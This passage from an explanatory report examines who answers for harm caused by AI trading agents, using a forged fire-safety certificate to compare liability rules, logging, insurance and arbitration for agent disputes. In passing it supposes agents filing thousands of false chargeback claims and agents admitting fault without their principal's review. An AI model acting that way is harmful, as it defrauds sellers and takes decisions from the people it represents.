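Better information may also matter more than better haggling. Before the book swap, each agent had a five-minute chat with its owner and then ranked ten books. Agents agreed with their owners about which of two books ranked higher for 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents had too little information about the people they represented. A purchasing agent that lacks information about which hinges fit the spring range has the same problem, whatever model it runs on.

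No minimal rule can remove the advantage of a stronger agent. Disclosing the model would only partly help, since the better-known model may not be the better bargainer. Even the message format affects who gains. When Liang and Xu let agents exchange only numbers, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while the stronger Gemini models' results shifted in favour of sellers. Allowing only numerical offers in a marketplace would therefore unintentionally move money between its users.

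The furniture maker can use a better model, or it can rely less on bargaining. If it collects quotes from several suppliers and takes the cheapest suitable one, the price it pays depends more on competition than on its agent's skill, as long as the suppliers' agents don't coordinate their prices.

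## Who bears the loss when an agent causes harm?

An agent that bargains badly costs its own principal money, but an agent's mistake can also hurt people who had no part in the deal. Suppose the furniture maker needs the 20,000 hinges for fire doors, and its purchasing agent asks for a fire-safety certificate. The supplier's selling agent gets a forged one from an outside document service and passes it on without checking it. A builder installs the doors in a hotel. When a fire starts in the kitchen, the hinges give way, and the fire does 500,000 euros of damage to the building and burns a guest. Neither the hotel company nor the guest has a contract with the supplier or the furniture maker.

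### Three kinds of loss

The furniture maker has paid the supplier for hinges it can't use, and their contract mostly settles who bears that loss. Under the CISG, the supplier generally owes damages for hinges that don't match the contract, even if it wasn't careless. These damages can include foreseeable sums that the furniture maker has to pay its own customers, but the CISG doesn't cover a seller's liability for death or injury.

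The hotel company and the guest are third parties, so their claims depend on tort law, which covers harm outside contracts. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have good methods for making an agent do what its principal wants but have thought much less about third parties, who are central to the law of agency.

An agent can also cause a loss to its own principal. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) gives the example of an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The customer authorised the spending and the airline delivered what the agent ordered, so neither has obviously done anything wrong. Wagman finds no rule that decides who should pay. In practice, the principal usually bears the loss unless a contract shifts it. JPMorgan, for example, leaves losses from a customer's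 AI agent with the customer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

The hotel company could try to blame at least five businesses:

| Possible payer | The case against it | Its likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier, which deployed the agent | It made the hinges and let its agent send safety documents unchecked | Someone else forged the certificate |
| The model developer | Its model didn't notice the forgery | It sold a general-purpose model and didn't choose this use |
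| The agent vendor, which built the selling agent around the model | It left out a certificate check | The supplier could have added one |
| The marketplace where the agents met | It let the supplier advertise fire-rated hinges | It only introduced the firms |
| The payment provider | It paid for the hinges | The payment didn't cause the fire |

The furniture maker may have to pay too, because it built the doors and could have tested the hinges.

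### Fault, strict and vicarious liability

Under fault liability, the hotel company has to show that someone was careless and that this caused the damage. The supplier looks careless if it could easily have asked the testing laboratory whether the certificate was genuine. The case against the model developer is harder to prove, since the developer may not have known that anyone used its model for fire certificates.

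Strict liability does not require carelessness, but it does require a specific trigger, which in product liability is a defective product. Hinges that fail in a fire are defective if people could expect them to hold. The supplier is therefore liable as the maker of the hinges, whether an agent or a human clerk sent the certificate. Strict liability for the selling agent is less certain, because the hotel company would have to show that the agent was defective and that this defect, as well as the hinges, caused the damage.

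Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, as when an employer pays for a clerk's carelessness. It fits AI agents badly, because only people and organisations can commit a legal wrong. If a supplier's agent misses a forgery, a court could instead ask whether a careful clerk would have noticed it, and hold the supplier liable if so. Without a rule like this, a company could reduce its liability by replacing its clerks with software.

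### Who could have prevented the fire most cheaply?

Wagman suggests settling in advance who pays, for example by asking which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost (the "least-cost avoider"). Payment cards offer a precedent. When the card industry introduced chips, it made whichever party hadn't adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade.

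The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison. Suppose a false certificate leads to a fire in one of every 1,000 orders, and each fire causes 500,000 euros in damage. The expected loss is 500 euros per order.

| Precaution | Cost per order | Fires prevented | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier checks the laboratory's register | €20 | 90% | €450 | €430 |
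| Marketplace screens documents for signs of forgery | €5 | 40% | €200 | €195 |
| Furniture maker fire-tests a sample of hinges | €300 | 95% | €475 | €175 |
| Model developer trains the model to question documents | €10 | 20% | €100 | €90 |
| Hotel has its doors tested | €800 | 95% | €475 | −€325 |

The supplier's check brings the largest net gain, although the marketplace has the cheapest precaution and the furniture maker has one of the most effective. Making the supplier pay for fires gives it a reason to spend the 20 euros. Fault liability can have the same effect if courts treat a failure to take worthwhile precautions as carelessness. The US judge Learned Hand proposed such a test in 1947.

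The supplier's check leaves an expected loss of 50 euros per order. If the marketplace's screening still catches 40% of the remaining forgeries, it saves another 20 euros at a cost of 5, so both precautions are worthwhile. A supplier that bears the full loss has a reason to pay the marketplace for the screening.

The best choice of who should bear the loss can change with the technology. If the laboratory had no register and each check cost the supplier 350 euros, the supplier's net gain would fall to 100 euros and the marketplace would become the best choice. A rule that one type of company always pays could therefore become outdated. Nobody has good figures yet for how often agents pass on false documents.

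### Europe's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive. The new text, published by the Council of the EU, expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It excludes information, so the forged certificate isn't a product.

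Only natural persons, or those who take over their claims, can get compensation. The guest can claim for burns and a ruined suitcase without proving that anyone was careless. The hotel company can't claim for its building, both because it isn't a natural person and because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A family that owned the hotel and lived in it might be able to claim, since the building would then also have a private use.

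The guest can sue the supplier as the maker of the hinges, or the furniture maker as the maker of the doors. The furniture maker is also liable for the hinges because it imported them from a supplier outside the EU. Each is liable to the guest for the full amount, and whichever pays can try to recover money from the other. Neither can reduce the guest's compensation by blaming the forger.

The directive matters more for agents that control physical things. If an AI agent had switched off the hotel's sprinklers, the guest could sue the agent's maker. The directive also treats a firm that sells an agent under its own brand as a maker. A maker that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour. But the directive excludes purely financial losses, the kind trading agents are most likely to cause, so the furniture maker couldn't use it to recover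 the price of unwanted hinges.

The hotel company has to rely on national law. In Germany, it would need to show that the hinges were defective and damaged its building. The manufacturer would then have to disprove its own fault, under a rule German courts have applied since 1968. This rule helps the hotel company against the supplier, but much less against the agent vendor or the marketplace.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault claims over harm caused by AI easier. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a fault caused the damage. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in October 2025 because it did not expect governments to agree.

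The dispute returned in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, arguing that AI firms should be liable for harm as other manufacturers are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and doesn't give the hotel company a claim for damages.

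### The same fire in California and Vietnam

Courts often apply the tort law of the place where the damage happened, so moving the hotel can change the result.

In *Agentic AI Part II*, the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to apply existing agency, product and contract law to AI agents. In California, strict product liability often covers damage to a business's property as well as injuries, so the hotel company would have a better claim against the hinge maker there than under the EU directive.

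Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has also barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The supplier therefore can't defend itself by saying that its selling agent acted on its own. It can still argue that the forger caused the fire, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the furniture maker shares the fault.

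An agent vendor may also be directly liable in the US. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. A court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it. Because the decision only let the case continue and concerned discrimination law, it offers limited guidance on false certificates.

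In Vietnam, a company that deploys a high-risk AI system must compensate victims even if it followed all the rules, under article 29 of the law translated in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company is exempt only if the victim caused the damage intentionally or the damage came from an emergency or an event beyond anyone's control.

This rule probably wouldn't apply to the selling agent. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) describes a list of 46 systems, 31 of which concern transport. None of the groups the article describes includes sales agents, but the list does include bank systems that automatically carry out large electronic transactions. A Vietnamese bank could therefore face strict liability for its payment system while the company whose agent made the deal would not.

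A deployer that has to pay may not be able to recover the cost. In the government portal's translation of the law, it can ask the agent's provider or developer for reimbursement "subject to any agreement between the parties". Viet Nam News' translation, *Law on Artificial Intelligence part 3*, allows this only "if there is an agreement". A careful deployer would therefore put a right to reimbursement in its contract with the vendor.

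For other AI systems, Vietnam's Civil Code applies. According to the English version published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, anyone who damages another's property, intentionally or not, must pay compensation. If several parties jointly cause the damage, they share the cost according to their degrees of fault, or equally if nobody can determine these. A court may reduce the compensation if the harm was unintentional and the amount is very large compared with the payer's finances.

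| | Germany | California | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured guest | Strict liability of the hinge and door makers | Strict liability for the defective product | General duty to compensate |
| Hotel company's building | Fault liability, but a manufacturer must disprove its fault | Strict liability in many cases | General duty to compensate |
| Small firm facing a huge claim | No cap on the guest's compensation under the directive | No general cap | Court may reduce an unintentional wrongdoer's payment |

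### Tracing a fault through several agents

A court can hold the supplier liable for the hinges without knowing how its agent got the certificate. To share the cost among the supplier, the agent vendor and the document service, someone has to find out which agent, firm or component caused the outcome.

Srinivasan explains on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog why current US law makes this difficult. The rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer chose the components in advance, but an agent may choose another company's agent while it works. The supplier may not know that its selling agent used the document service. Courts can divide responsibility among several wrongdoers, but they need evidence of what each contributed.

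Srinivasan proposes a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another. It would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. For the hinge order, the entry should also include:

- the principal and the mandate under which the agent acted
- the versions of the model and the surrounding software
- the time and an order number that every firm uses
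- a hash of any document the agent received or sent.

The hashes would show whether the forged certificate was already false when the supplier's agent received it. A shared order number lets investigators match records from different firms, a link that is missing in the Fortune example of the unwanted shirt. The article also recommends a check before each action and records that reveal later changes. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require some agents to keep real-time records, but it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

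Each firm will want to keep its own detailed logs, because they contain prices and trade secrets. The firms can prevent later tampering by exchanging signed hashes of the log entries as they go. In a dispute, each must produce entries that match the hashes the other holds. A neutral party could store a copy, but it would learn a lot about both businesses. Neither arrangement helps if a firm deletes its log, so the contract should set a retention period and a consequence for missing records.

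Under the Product Liability Directive, once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A maker therefore has a reason to keep logs that would clear it. Vietnam's AI law requires companies to give system logs to inspectors for purposes that include determining responsibility, but that doesn't necessarily let the hotel company see them.

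Complete logs may not be enough to identify a culprit. Suppose the certificate is genuine but covers last year's hinge. The laboratory's agent confirms that it is "valid", meaning authentic. The supplier's agent passes on the word "valid", and the furniture maker's agent takes it to mean that the certificate covers the hinges in the order. As with the two readings of "1 March", each agent did what its designers intended. The failure arose only because the laboratory's agent and the furniture maker's agent understood "valid" differently.

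The law then needs a rule for dividing the loss. Equal shares would cost the laboratory, the supplier and the furniture maker about 166,700 euros each. Under joint and several liability, the hotel company could collect all 500,000 euros from any liable firm, which would then have to recover the others' shares from them. This seems fairer to the hotel company, because the firms hold the logs and are better able to argue about fault among themselves. But a laboratory with a tiny share of the blame might have to pay the full amount if the others were bankrupt.

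Srinivasan also suggests presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible. This presumption could work when a purchasing agent delegates work to a transport agent. It fits the hinge sale poorly, because neither firm's agent directs the other.

### A named party, insurance and caps

Three proposals could become part of a shared minimum without making national liability laws the same. The simplest would require every agent to have a named party that answers for it, normally the principal. Credentials could link that party to the agent, so the hotel company would know whom to sue. National law would still decide whether that party owed anything.

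The rule needs a consequence for agents without a named party. The Product Liability Directive already does something similar for goods. If nobody can identify a responsible company within the EU, the injured person can ask a distributor to name one or its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't do so within a month becomes liable. A marketplace could likewise bear the loss from any agent whose principal it can't identify, which would give it a strong reason to check identities.

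Naming a party to bear the loss does little good if that party can't pay. Suppose the supplier could lose at most 20,000 euros before going bankrupt, and has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing that amount. Checking the laboratory's register would cut that chance by 90%, which is worth 18 euros to the supplier. The check costs 20 euros, so the supplier would skip it, even though it would save 450 euros overall.

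Compulsory insurance would compensate the hotel company and could also restore the supplier's incentive to check. An insurer would have to charge at least 500 euros per order without the check and 50 with it, plus its own costs. The incentive returns only if the insurer can verify that the supplier makes the checks, because otherwise the supplier can buy the cheaper policy and stop checking.

Car insurance shows how cover can work across borders. Under the Green Card system, a visiting driver's insurance is valid in dozens of countries. If a German driver causes a crash in Turkey, a Turkish bureau can compensate the victim under Turkish rules and recover the money through the German insurer. The countries have to recognise each other's insurance, but they don't need the same liability law.

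AI agents are harder to insure than cars because many of them share the same model and can fail together. An insurer covering 10,000 orders with the same risk as the example would expect ten fires and 5 million euros in claims. If the shared model failed to detect a new kind of forgery and the rate rose to one fire in 100 orders, claims would reach 50 million euros. Insurers also have little data on losses caused by agents, and a high minimum premium could exclude small firms. Compulsory insurance therefore makes more sense for agents that could injure people than for agents that buy screws.

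A cap would make the risk easier to insure. The Montreal Convention, which governs international air transport, limits a carrier's liability for cargo to 26 special drawing rights (units based on a basket of major currencies) per kilogram. In return, the owner of damaged cargo normally doesn't have to prove that the carrier was careless. If the hinges weigh two tonnes, the cap is 52,000 units, which is more than the 40,000-euro price of the order.

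Mistakes by AI agents have no natural unit, such as weight, for setting a liability cap. The two firms could agree on a multiple of the order's value, such as 80,000 euros for this order. That seems reasonable for losses between themselves, since each can adjust its price or insure against the rest. But if the cap also applied to the fire, the hotel company would be left with 420,000 euros of damage, even though it never accepted the cap. A cap that is too low also discourages precautions. If it were below about 22,200 euros, the supplier would again have no financial reason to spend 20 euros on the check.

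The EU's Product Liability Directive rules out a general cap, because it bars contracts and national laws from limiting what a maker owes an injured person. A shared cap could therefore cover claims between the trading firms, but not the guest's claim for burns. Of the three proposals, requiring a named party comes closest to a minimal rule, because it leaves national law to determine when someone is liable and for how much.

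### Should an agent be a legal person?

If the law made the selling agent a legal person, the hotel company could sue the agent. Supporters compare the agent to a company, which can own property and owe damages although it isn't human. The law could require each agent to hold capital or insurance, so that victims would have one defendant able to pay. They wouldn't need to work out whether the developer, vendor or deployer made the mistake. Legal personhood is most attractive when a failure results from several agents interacting and nobody is clearly at fault.

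In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to explore a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced autonomous robots. By 2020, Parliament had rejected legal personality for AI.

The main objection is that companies could use it to escape their debts. The supplier could give its agent 10,000 euros, let it make risky deals and keep the profits. After the fire, the hotel company would get only the 10,000 euros, and the supplier's other assets would be safe. A minimum capital requirement would help, but the money or insurance would still have to come from a person or company. The law could simply require that party to insure the agent directly.

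It would also be hard to decide what the legal person is. A company can copy its agent a thousand times, replace its model, or delete it after a bad deal. The law would need rules on whether each copy has its own debts and whether a new version inherits the old one's.

A firm that wants to keep an agent's risks separate can already put the agent in a subsidiary, which has its own accounts, directors and registration. Courts in many countries can sometimes hold the parent company liable if it abuses this arrangement. In the hinge trade, giving the agent legal personality would add little to this, and the hotel company would still need someone with money to pay for the fire.

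## How can disputes between agents' principals be decided?

Once the company that answers for an agent has been named, someone still has to decide what the firms agreed on, what happened, and whether that company owes anything. Making that decision has to cost less than the dispute is worth.

### A 40,000-euro dispute and a 5-dollar one

The furniture maker might have two complaints. The hinges arrived with the wrong screw holes, and it wants its 40,000 euros back. Its purchasing agent also paid 5 dollars for a file of supposedly current steel prices that was a month old. Fifteen minutes of an employee's time costs more than the file, so complaining about it makes sense only if it takes people almost no work.

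A procedure cheap enough for the file would be too crude for the hinges, because mistakes cost more when more money is at stake. The average cost of a procedure, including its mistakes, is

cost of deciding + chance of a mistake × amount in dispute

Suppose software charges 10 cents and gets one dispute in five wrong, while an arbitrator charges 3,000 dollars or euros (the difference doesn't matter here) and gets one in 20 wrong.

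| | Steel-price file (5) | Hinges (40,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides | 1.10 | 8,000.10 |
| Arbitrator decides | 3,000.25 | 5,000 |

With these figures, the arbitrator becomes the better choice at about 20,000. If the software got only one dispute in ten wrong, that threshold would rise to about 60,000, but someone would still have to inspect the screw holes.

### Arbitration across borders

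For a dispute as large as the one over the hinges, the usual alternative to a foreign court is arbitration, in which the firms pay a private person or panel to make a binding decision. It has four stages:

1. The firms agree to arbitrate, usually in a clause of their contract.
2. They choose a seat, such as Singapore. The seat's arbitration law applies and its courts can annul the award, even if every hearing takes place by video.
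3. The arbitrator considers both sides' evidence and issues an award, which states who owes what.
4. If the loser doesn't pay, the winner asks a court in a country where the loser has assets to enforce the award.

The last stage depends on the New York Convention (Centre for International Law, *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*, 1958). Member countries must enforce foreign awards, and they can't impose much harsher conditions or higher fees than they do for domestic ones. The convention's online list of *Contracting States* has 172 parties, including Germany since 1961 and Vietnam since 1995. Vietnam joined with reservations on reciprocity and commercial disputes, but neither should stop it from enforcing a Singapore award about hinges, because Singapore is also a party and the dispute is commercial.

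If the supplier loses and won't pay, the furniture maker takes the award, the arbitration agreement and certified translations to a Vietnamese court. The court may refuse enforcement only on the grounds in article V. The supplier has to prove any of the first five grounds in the table that it relies on, while the court can raise the last two itself.

| Ground for refusal | How it could arise |
|---|---|
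| A party lacked capacity, or the agreement is invalid | The supplier never validly accepted the arbitration clause |
| A party had no proper notice or couldn't present its case | The notice went to an address that only the supplier's agent reads |
| The award goes beyond what the parties submitted | The arbitrator also rules on last year's order |
| The panel or procedure was not what the parties agreed | They chose a human arbitrator, but software made the decision |
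| The award isn't binding yet, or a court has annulled or suspended it | A court in Singapore has set it aside |
| The enforcing country doesn't allow arbitration of the subject | The award decides whether a patent is valid |
| Enforcement would violate that country's public policy | The payment would breach sanctions |

An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law isn't on the list. If the arbitrator misreads a drawing and blames the supplier for screw holes that the furniture maker itself specified, the supplier normally still has to pay. This is harsh, but if courts could rehear every case, the firms would have to pay to have the same dispute decided twice.

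Enforcement is less certain in practice. Rajah & Tann's *When "Legality Review" Risks Slipping into "Merits Review"* (2026) explains that Vietnamese courts have no power to re-examine the merits of a foreign award, but warns that they can drift into doing so. In a database cited by Chambers' *Litigation 2025* (2025), 30 of 82 foreign awards (37%) did not gain recognition in Vietnam. Vietnam Law Magazine reports older figures of 25 refusals in 53 requests under a 2004 code. Both rates may overstate the risk for a typical award, because a loser with no good defence often pays without a court case. But if the furniture maker did face a 37% risk of refusal, an award of 40,000 euros would be worth only about 25,000 to it, before legal costs. Holding the money in escrow until the dispute ends would avoid this risk.

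### Can an agent agree to arbitration?

Article II of the New York Convention requires an agreement in writing, which includes an arbitration clause that the parties have signed or that appears in "an exchange of letters or telegrams". UNCITRAL recommended in 2006 that courts treat these as examples, not a complete list. If both agents send messages that contain the clause and both firms keep them, the result looks much like an exchange of telegrams. A clause that the supplier only publishes online, even through the Legal Context Protocol, is weaker evidence of agreement unless the buyer's agent sends a reply that refers to it.

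According to KPMG Law's *Germany is modernizing its arbitration law*, the German government presented a draft law on 10 June 2026 to update a provision that still mentions faxes and telegrams. Freshfields reports that the new version would accept any means of communication that leaves a record of the arbitration agreement, including messaging apps. Under the draft, agents' stored messages should therefore qualify if the firms choose a German seat of arbitration.

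If a company's agent accepts an arbitration clause, a court will probably treat the acceptance as the company's own, as with other terms, even if the company never meant to give up its right to go to court. The company can prevent an argument about this by listing in the agent's mandate the seats and arbitration institutions the agent may accept. The supplier's agent can then check the list before relying on the clause.

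The firms should also agree on where to send a notice of arbitration. According to UNCITRAL (2026), the commission adopted texts in July to make electronic notices easier to use. In earlier discussions, some delegates wanted these notices to go only to an address the recipient had designated for them, because a broader rule could deprive the recipient of a fair hearing. A person should read the inbox at that address, since an agent might mistake a notice of arbitration for advertising.

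### Awards that AI helps to write

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, combine an AI arbitrator with a human one. Both firms must consent. They submit their arguments and documents online, and each can comment on the AI's summaries of its case. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator, whom the AI has selected from the association's roster, can approve, edit or rewrite the draft before signing it.

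A claim costs 2,500 dollars, about 5% of the hinge order's value and 500 times the price of the steel-price file. If both sides use all the time allowed, a case without a counterclaim takes about nine weeks, plus the comment stage. The award is due within five business days of that stage, so the human arbitrator has little time to study the evidence. The rules don't require the arbitrator to form an opinion before reading the AI's draft, and a busy arbitrator may accept a plausible draft too readily.

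Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes an arbitrator in Québec who dismissed a claim for 1.225 million Canadian dollars, citing only legal sources that didn't exist. In April 2026 the Québec Superior Court annulled the award, concluding that he had delegated the decision to AI. The arbitrator told a trade publication that he had written the award himself, then asked an AI tool to add authorities and didn't check them. Even on that account, the invented sources were central to the published reasoning.

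The court didn't ban the use of AI, and it accepted that an award could survive minor errors. The case concerned a domestic award, but Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the provision the court applied closely resembles the convention's ground about the panel and procedure. Most courts that apply that ground look for a serious defect or an effect on the result.

The AI's role in an award under the American Arbitration Association's rules seems fairly safe, because the parties have agreed to it and a person makes the final decision. An award made by AI alone is much riskier, even if both firms wanted one. French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator, according to Mayer Brown. Wolters Kluwer's *UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting* argues that the model law could support automated steps such as scheduling a hearing, but doesn't cover awards made entirely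 by machines.

Awards that exist only as computer files raise a separate problem, because the winner must supply an authenticated original or a certified copy under the New York Convention. Orangi reports in *UNCITRAL Working Group II Examines Enforcement Questions Surrounding Electronic Arbitral Awards* that delegates met in February 2026 to work on this problem. In July, UNCITRAL adopted a recommendation on how to interpret the convention and revised its model law on arbitration. Under the wording that UNCITRAL's working group had approved, courts shouldn't refuse an award solely because it is electronic. An arbitrator could issue an electronic award if the parties agree or neither objects. The recommendation doesn't bind courts, and it concerns only the form of an award, so it wouldn't make an award written by an unsupervised machine enforceable.

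Germany's draft law takes a similar approach. Reed Smith reports that it would allow electronic awards with qualified electronic signatures, provided no party objects.

### Card chargebacks

Card networks handle huge numbers of small disputes, mostly without a hearing. A customer complains to the bank that issued the card, usually within about 120 days. The bank chooses a reason from the network's fixed list, such as goods that never arrived, and takes the money back through the seller's bank. The seller can accept this chargeback or send evidence, such as a delivery receipt. If the banks still disagree, the card network decides and charges the loser a fee that can reach hundreds of dollars.

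In this system, each bank agrees by contract to the network's rules, and each seller agrees to follow them in its contract with its own bank. A shop in Hanoi and a customer in Stuttgart can therefore use the same procedure even though their consumer laws differ. The banks can also return the money without a court order, so the customer doesn't have to enforce a ruling in Vietnam.

But even chargebacks are expensive when the dispute is over a 5-dollar file. Payment companies often charge the seller 15 dollars or more for each one, so a seller would rather refund the buyer than argue. Some customers exploit this by making false complaints, and an agent programmed to recover as much money as possible could do the same thousands of times.

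### Domain names

ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet domain names, adopted its Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) in 1999. It deals mainly with cybersquatting, in which someone registers a name to profit from someone else's trademark. Everyone who registers a .com name accepts the UDRP, because ICANN requires the companies that sell these names to include it in their customers' contracts.

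To win, the trademark owner has to prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith. At WIPO, the largest provider of these proceedings, a case before a one-person panel costs $1,500 for up to five names. The registrant has 20 days to respond. The panel can cancel or transfer the name but can't award damages. The company that sold the name waits ten business days before carrying out the decision, and doesn't carry it out if the registrant goes to court in that time.

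The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) did not require countries to adopt the same trademark law. A German or a Vietnamese trademark can support a complaint, and national law determines whether the trademark is valid. The UDRP covers only cases of bad faith, so most of the difficult conflicts fall outside it. If two honest companies have rights to the same name in different countries, a court has to decide between them.

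A marketplace for AI agents could copy this arrangement. Its terms could require every user to accept a procedure for deciding a few narrow questions, such as whether the seller delivered a file and whether the file has the promised date. The procedure could only release or return money held in escrow, and either firm could still go to court. It would work less well for the hinges. The seller of a domain name can easily transfer it, but once the supplier has its 40,000 euros, the marketplace can do little more than close the supplier's account.

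### The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol

Stone (2026) proposes the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP), a procedure designed for AI agents. ADRP is an Internet-Draft from one company, SwarmSync.AI, and not an IETF standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF, and they expire after six months. ADRP's first version covers only deals between US businesses, so it couldn't apply to the hinge order, but the order is still a useful test of its rules.

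Since a signed log doesn't show that the result was what the principal wanted, ADRP separates disputes that code can settle from disputes about meaning. Code handles broken signatures, agents exceeding the terms of their orders, expired authority, timestamps in an impossible sequence, and contradictions with outside data. Arbitrators handle poor quality, ambiguous orders, missed deadlines, and goods that match their description but don't suit the buyer's purpose. Software has to check that each complaint is in the right category, since a buyer might otherwise present a complaint about bad steel as one about a faulty signature.

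Each principal signs an arbitration mandate in advance, naming the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. Each order also lists acceptance criteria, some of which software can test. For the steel-price file, one criterion could be that every price is less than a week old. For the hinges, software could check that an inspection report contains the right measurements, but not that the inspector took them properly.

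An agent that notices a problem can only flag it. The principal, or a delegate such as its compliance team, then decides whether to file a dispute. This fits the legal view that the agent isn't a party to the contract. It also means someone at the furniture maker has to review even a complaint about 5 dollars.

The rest depends on the deal's tier. L1 deals are final at once, so if the agent buys the file on those terms, there is no fee and no way to complain. In the table, the file is assumed to fall under L2. The hinge order falls under L3 because it is worth more than $1,000.

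| | Steel-price file (L2) | Hinges (L3) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | 72 hours | 14 days |
| 10% of the price | $0.50 | €4,000 |
| Minimum and maximum fee | $1 to $100 | $50 to $1,000 |
| Fee due | $1 | $1,000 |
| Who decides a dispute about meaning | AI panel | Human panel, with optional legal review |
| Deadline for the decision | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |

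The fee is 20% of the price of the file but about 2% of the price of the hinges. A filer who wins gets the fee back, while one who loses a frivolous case forfeits all of it. Ignoring other costs, the buyer gains on average from filing if its chance of winning is above 1 in 6 for the file or about 1 in 40 for the hinges. The fee therefore discourages weak complaints about small purchases much more than those about large ones.

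The loser pays a fee of 2% of the deal's value, which the arbitrators share. For the hinge deal, this is 800 euros, or about 267 euros each if three people decide the case. It may be hard to find qualified people who will examine a dispute about steel and screw holes within a day for that amount.

ADRP is inconsistent about what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. Its table of tiers gives the buyer a refund. Its text forbids treating a missed deadline as a decision on who was right, and recommends holding the money and appointing new arbitrators unless the principal's mandate sets another outcome. For the hinge order, the table's rule would return 40,000 euros to the buyer, while the text's rule would leave the money in escrow. The text's rule is safer because the table's would let a buyer with a weak case win by delaying or overloading the panel.

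### The Agentic Dispute Protocol

A similarly named proposal, *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (ADP; Kotecha, 2025), leaves much more to the agents. It sets out message formats for filing a dispute, answering it, submitting evidence and receiving a decision. ADP is also an Internet-Draft from one company, a dispute-resolution business called Consulate, and its expiry date was 17 April 2026. The text was still rough, and refers to a "Federal Dispute Act", apparently meaning the US Federal Arbitration Act.

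ADP lets the firms choose arbitration, mediation or an expert who applies an agreed formula. The people or AI systems that decide are called neutrals. An expert would suit the dispute over the steel-price file, since the contract could promise a refund for any file older than a week. Each decision comes as data for software and as a PDF for people. ADP's sample decision comes from two AI judges and one human. Such a panel could cause legal problems in a country that allows only human arbitrators.

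Under ADP, agents file disputes and respond to them without first asking their principals. This makes small claims much cheaper, but it's dangerous for large ones because a response can include admissions. If the supplier's agent carelessly admits that the screw holes are wrong, the supplier may lose 40,000 euros before anyone there has read the complaint. If the agent doesn't respond, the dispute service may decide against the supplier by default. Firms could combine the two drafts' approaches by letting agents handle disputes up to, say, 100 dollars and requiring a person to handle larger ones.

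### Vague orders and missing tests

Stone illustrates a dispute about meaning with a hotel booking. A company tells its agent to book a $250 room in Portland, and the agent books one in Portland, Maine, when the company meant Portland, Oregon. Every signature is valid, but the order never named the state. The panel returns $175 to the company and lets the seller keep $75. The company also loses half of its $25 filing fee.

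Such disputes may be common. According to Stone, about 40% of cases at Kleros, a decentralised arbitration service, are about ambiguous specifications. ADRP also includes estimates of 25% and 35–45% for the chance that a typical order would have good enough acceptance criteria, but these are guesses from a brainstorming session among what appear to be AI agents. The draft calls for a 90-day trial to find out.

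Writing better criteria takes time, so it makes little sense for a single 5-dollar purchase. It is more practical for a seller that offers the same file to thousands of customers, because one set of tests can cover them all. The hinge order is large enough to justify its own criteria, including a named inspector and a drawing that shows the position of each screw hole.

### Who chooses the arbitrators?

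SwarmSync selects the pool of arbitrators for ADRP. Software then draws a panel from the pool at random, in a way that others can verify, so neither firm can pick a panel that favours it. A random draw doesn't prevent bias if the whole pool favours sellers, perhaps because sellers bring SwarmSync most of its business.

The UDRP faced a similar complaint, because the trademark owner chooses the company that runs the case. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, found in 2001 that trademark owners won 83% of cases with one panellist and 60% of those with three. The gap is consistent with bias, because providers had more control over the choice of single panellists. But it doesn't prove bias, because registrants who never respond mostly end up with one panellist, and their cases tend to be weak.

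Another weakness of AI panels is that their members may all make the same mistakes. If each of five independent arbitrators is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. But if the five are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the panel is right only 80% of the time. Stone recommends choosing arbitrators with different operators, countries and model providers. Kotecha proposes that dispute services test both human and AI arbitrators for bias and publish the results. ADP's sample entry for a human arbitrator has a "fairness score" of 0.94, but the score would mean little to the furniture maker without a definition.

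### Silence and floods of claims

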